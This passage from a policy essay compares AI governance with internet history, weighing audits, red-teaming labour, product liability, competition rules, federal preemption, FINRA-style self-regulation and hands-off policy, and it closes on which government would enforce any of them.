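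*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) calls Harding's cases "curious examples" for a book about giving the public more say. Elon Musk now dominates the American space programme, reproductive rights divide the United States, and the internet's openness helped companies build tools for surveillance. The reviewer would have preferred controls on weapons of mass destruction, or public utilities such as water and electricity. Harding chose her cases partly because she thought they had gone well. Without studying failures too, she can't show which conditions led to success, for the same reason that a list of technologies with utopian promoters can't show which will go wrong.

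Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are very different. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, serve as a warning against a failed approach, or make an ambitious proposal seem thinkable. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some scholars conclude from this that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But Hatz also reports that the main weakness of such lessons is that nobody can rerun history with a different policy.

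People have also drawn opposite lessons from the web's history. In *Better Future through AI*, Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) used it to argue that governments should avoid regulating AI "until it becomes absolutely necessary". They believed that people would have been much less creative on Facebook and YouTube if regulators had treated those companies like traditional media from the start. They worked for Cognizant, a technology company with an interest in light regulation, but the argument is plausible. Critics of the platforms cite the same years to argue that waiting to regulate let foreseeable harms grow.

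Both sides may be right about what happened, so choosing between them depends on how much harm is acceptable for the sake of creativity and how quickly a mistake could be reversed. A government that waits too long to act on a misleading feed can still order changes to it, but it has no similar remedy once someone has copied the weights of a dangerous model.

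## What governance lessons do scholars of platforms draw?

People who studied the platforms, regulated them or worked for them have drawn at least six lessons for AI from the internet's record. Most of their proposals could work together, but other people conclude from the same record that governments should mostly leave AI companies alone.

### A legal right to check

Luca Belli helped work out the EU rules that guarantee researchers access to social media data, after American companies had opened their data to researchers and then withdrawn it. Belli thinks AI is now where social media was then, because chatbot makers run their own safety tests and ask the public to trust the results. He thinks California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act do little to change this. Under both laws, the company mostly picks the method and decides what counts as harmful behaviour.

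His model is European food law, which itself defines "safe". Food businesses are legally responsible for what they sell and must keep written procedures, and national authorities take samples. A chatbot regulator might similarly define what counts as an unacceptable answer to a suicidal teenager and have inspectors test for it.

No country regulates chatbots this way. The closest law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under it, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the platforms choose and pay the auditors the law requires. Belli's description of the AI Act is a little out of date, since The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models itself.

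The main objection is that checks can reassure people without protecting them. Feltri (2026) raises it in *Chi si fida dei revisori?* ("Who trusts the auditors?"), a response to Dario Amodei's suggestion that independent bodies such as METR should check AI models. He notes that outside auditors have certified company accounts for decades without stopping fraud, and that credit-rating agencies rated American mortgage-backed securities safe before the 2007 financial crisis. He expects private certificates to make a disaster more likely if they replace public control. His examples involve auditors who depend on the companies they judge, so they are a weaker argument against Belli's public inspectors.

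Inspectors would still need something reliable to measure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing advanced models. Benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the top, and a model may change a week after it is certified. There is also no agreed unit for measuring a model's willingness to deceive, as there is for bacteria in food.

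Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta and is now at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testing alone won't make advanced models safe and that someone also has to act on the findings (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### The people who do the testing

Platforms relied on thousands of contractors to review violent and abusive posts, and paid little attention to how the work affected them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

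Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote a well-known study of content moderation, thinks AI companies may repeat this with red-teaming. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical system* (2024), he and three colleagues ask whose values decide what counts as a harmful answer, and argue that researchers know too little about who does the work, under what contracts, and how it harms them psychologically. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for an OpenAI safety filter. OpenAI said its contractor was responsible for their pay and mental health support.

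Gillespie and colleagues mainly want computer scientists and social scientists to jointly study the work of testing AI models. A regulator could go further and make companies disclose who tests their models and under what conditions. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models but sets no conditions for the people who do the testing.

A company could reply that models increasingly test other models, which spares people the worst material. That will help, though someone still has to decide which answers count as failures. Testers who look for hacking ability don't usually face disturbing content, so the comparison with moderators fits consumer chatbots best. Outsourcing the tests also played a part in Anthropic's break-ins. Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells AI, so they see the work up close, but their employer has an interest in how people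 see it.

### Liability for design

Lawyers eventually got round Section 230's immunity by suing platforms over the design of their products rather than users' posts. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, whose app had a filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. The court reasoned that the parents' complaint was about the filter, which Snap had made, and not anyone's post. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in another case about product design.

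Applied to AI, this approach would make a company answer for a chatbot much as a carmaker answers for faulty brakes. Section 230's immunity is less of an obstacle here because a chatbot generates its own replies, and the law's two sponsors have said they don't think it covers generative AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The companies in that case later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling.

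The EU has gone furthest. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Disclosure matters because the families suing OpenAI know much less about ChatGPT than OpenAI does. In the United States, Fair Observer describes a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would create federal product liability for chatbots, and a California bill that would set specific damages for harm a platform causes a child through lack of ordinary care. The California bill covers only social media, but the article suggests it as a model for chatbots.

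Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that a lab that caused a catastrophe would probably go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. A lab therefore has little financial reason to care whether a very large disaster becomes even larger. Insurance doesn't solve this, because private insurers cover nuclear plants for only $500 million and the government has to cover losses above that. Courts also act slowly, and usually only after someone has been hurt.

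Brookings' *From bans to recalls* proposes that companion chatbots should need approval before sale, as medicines do, and that regulators should be able to recall those already on sale. In other industries, most recalls are voluntary, but companies agree to them partly because a regulator could order them. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) warns against copying social media rules wholesale, especially age checks and outright bans. ITIF, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, still accepts that recent child suicides show a need for chatbot rules. Its warning applies less to liability, which lets companies choose their own safeguards.

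### Controlling bottlenecks

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) takes his lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained the indecency rules Barlow denounced. Congress told the Commission to find and open the bottlenecks that established companies could use to shut out competitors, such as the telephone line into each home, and didn't try to guess which technology would win. The Commission passed more than a hundred rules and other measures to open these bottlenecks.

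The Act did not cover the new internet companies. Google and Facebook had grown on open standards and on networks that had to carry their traffic. Once they were large, they bought rivals, favoured their own services and made it hard for newcomers to reach users. They also left the public to bear the loss of privacy and the harm to children.

Wheeler sees four layers in the AI industry where a company could do the same: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications that people use. He expects competition to reduce profits from models, so their owners will move into applications and tie customers to them. His remedy has two steps, run by an independent expert agency:

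1. Companies that control an essential layer must offer access to it on fair and equal terms, subject to limits for safety and national security.
2. The agency then oversees effects, through safety audits, civil rights and consumer protection, and competition law.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies a similar idea to the largest platforms. It covers cloud services and virtual assistants but has no separate category for AI models.

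Wheeler himself raises the main objection, which is that industries consolidated anyway. Mergers reunited much of the old AT&T after an antitrust case had broken it up, and a few companies came to dominate cable. He concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance, but one could also conclude that it doesn't work very well against economies of scale. Training the best models costs so much that the AI industry could easily consolidate in the same way.

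Wheeler also argues that the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they can't see or test. This argument confuses an inspector's access with a competitor's. American regulators inspect nuclear plants without letting rival companies run them, and a few labs may be easier to inspect than many. Open access could also make AI less safe if it put dangerous abilities in more hands, which is presumably why he allows exceptions.

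Wheeler has since turned to self-regulation, arguing in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) that labs' decisions have to serve the public interest. After the White House Accord, he objected more specifically in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to decide how much oversight they get.

He does not oppose using companies' expertise. When lab chiefs asked G7 leaders in June for common international standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforced. Its precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore them.

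### Weak laws that replace stronger ones

Rebecca Coyne draws her lesson from spam. By 2003, 36 American states had passed laws against it. Twenty-two required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which made adverts easy to filter, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial e-mail unless the recipient had agreed to receive it.

Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act almost unanimously. It banned deceptive subject lines and required a way to unsubscribe, but it also overrode most of the state rules that went further. Recipients lost the right to sue, and the Federal Trade Commission had to enforce the law without extra money or staff. Ron Wyden, a main sponsor who had also co-written Section 230, argued that e-mail ignores state borders, so "a state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense". The following year the security company MX Logic found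 that 97 per cent of spam broke the new law.

In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Issues in Science and Technology), Coyne sees the same argument in the AI debate. OpenAI warned the White House in 2025 about a "patchwork of regulations", and the US Chamber of Commerce used nearly the same words. That year, Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to ban state AI laws for ten years. President Trump then issued an executive order that tied states' eligibility for broadband grants to dropping AI laws his administration considers too onerous.

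Congress has not overridden the states' AI laws so far. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts three states with laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models: California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes these laws as a foundation for a national one. Whether a national law repeats CAN-SPAM depends on whether it is stricter than the laws it replaces, and on who has the money and the right to enforce it. Coyne accepts that a single national rule is sometimes sensible.

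She doesn't show that the state laws would have worked. She admits that spammers are hard to trace and quick to change methods, and AOL saw more spam from abroad after the law passed. California's ban never took effect because CAN-SPAM came into force on the day it was due to start. EU rules have required prior consent since the early 2000s, and Europeans still get spam. Private filters have reduced the spam in most people's inboxes more than any law has, though spam still makes up nearly half of all e-mail. Her stronger point is that Congress ended the state experiments before anyone could learn from them.

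### A FINRA for AI

Several AI companies now favour a model from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or ban it permanently.

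The FINRA model is a form of the co-regulation that Rubinstein recommends, with compulsory membership added. A brokerage that leaves FINRA has to stop trading, which removes the free-rider problem that weakened the privacy programmes.

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes that Congress create an agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum, a group that most leading labs already belong to, and require every leading lab to join. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. The Forum could suspend a model released without them, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. Thomas thinks this would end the competitive pressure that made Anthropic drop its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. He overstates that pressure when he writes that Anthropic had "no choice", because the company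 has since delayed a training run.

In June 2026, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It cited FINRA as a precedent, but FARO and FINRA differ in important ways.

| | FINRA | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent majority | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated proportions |
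| Rules | Common rules that the SEC can reject | At first, each lab's own safety framework; common standards later |
| Checks | FINRA examines firms itself | Labs hire auditors once a year |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, permanent bans | Not specified |

The first audits under Google's plan would check only whether a lab had followed its own framework, which the lab can loosen. Auditors would read a predefined set of documents, the lab could correct problems before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive the report. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might describe how to misuse a model. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, also called the audits "independent, voluntary" in a summary of the plan, so a lab might be able to refuse them.

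Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to the industry's role in funding and governing its own regulator. He would require a public-interest majority on the board, funding fixed by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the labs. He also objects to the plan's scope. Google would limit the new regulator to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave chatbots mostly to existing law. Google does support some new rules to protect children, including a ban on rewards that make chatbots feel like games. But the AI harms that have reached the courts so far are mostly everyday ones that the regulator wouldn't cover.

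On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a more demanding version. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Nguyen and colleagues, who include former AI advisers to the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, don't want industry money to fund decisions about what "safe" means. Labs would instead pay for shared testing tools, and each funding agreement would guarantee access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a lab couldn't withdraw its funding or its models.

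Congress hasn't created such a body, and the September Accord didn't include one. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Finance is not an entirely reassuring example, because FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud even under public supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, allows such bodies only a small part in regulating AI, and he worries about rules that protect a few established companies. Thomas replies that a dozen labs are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, and that compliance costs are trivial beside the billions that training requires. But a dozen very rich members would also find it easier to dominate their regulator.

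### The case for repeating 1997

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has long said that the Clinton administration got internet policy right. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they will cause serious harm. He prefers to deal with problems afterwards, through the courts and existing consumer law. He has called for a "learning period" during which states would not regulate AI, similar to the ban Cruz proposed.

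Good evidence supports part of this view. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American internet companies outgrew their European and Asian rivals largely because American law was more lenient on liability, copyright and privacy. Regulation can also do harm that is easy to overlook. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that half as many new apps were released. Some of the lost apps may have misused data, but the researchers estimated that consumers were worse off overall.

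This argument understates how much regulation there was in the 1990s. Telephone companies had to connect their customers to any internet provider, and Wheeler credits open networks with much of the internet's early growth. The United States also had a huge home market, plenty of venture capital and decades of federal research money. Lenient law probably contributed to the internet's success, but nobody can say how much.

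City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, prefers self-regulation to no regulation. Drawing on the law professor Aram Gavoor, it argues that technical rules go out of date faster than Congress can revise them, and that a good industry scheme reduces the threat of outside regulation. The point about outdated rules is sound, and Thomas starts from it too. The point about outside regulation is less reassuring, given how the privacy programmes ended. The article also claims that American aviation went 50 years without its own regulator, but Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

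Official American policy has largely followed Thierer. According to the Hoover Institution, the executive order that set up voluntary model reviews in June 2026 also specified that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. Trump had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership.

### Which government?

The administration has been less hands-off than its orders suggest. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* cites as an example of opaque, improvised governance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking led officials to intervene again over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By August, ARI said the administration regularly blocked releases on "unspecified criteria".

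Karpf thinks the hardest problem for anyone who wants AI regulation is the government that would carry it out. He is sure that AI companies will never restrain themselves, but he responds to calls for government regulation by asking, "THIS government?" He expects Trump to give the job to relatives or political allies, and he thinks cuts to the federal workforce have destroyed expertise that will take years to rebuild. Karpf says he would have backed strong regulation under a President Harris, so his objection is partly to one administration. But under any president, a regulator with the power to block a model for safety reasons could also use that power to punish its maker, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

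Others who disagree with Karpf about companies share the worry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The proposals differ in how much they depend on the president. Juries and judges decide liability cases, and states can enforce their own laws unless Congress overrides them. A FINRA for AI would be more exposed to presidential influence, since the supervising agency would have the final say over its rules. Wheeler's expert agency would need real independence to work.

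Karpf wants to slow the industry by opposing new data centres, and hopes a financial crash will weaken the companies. Local campaigns have some force. Finn Brunton, a historian of spam, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Alternative Visions of the Internet* that people are starting to act towards technology as citizens and not just as customers. But refusing a data centre doesn't get any AI model tested, and the company can build elsewhere. Slower growth would also help only if someone used the time to rebuild the government's expertise, and much of that work remains. Third Way puts the budget of the federal centre that tests AI models at $15 million, a little over 1 per cent of what FINRA spends on regulating stockbrokers.
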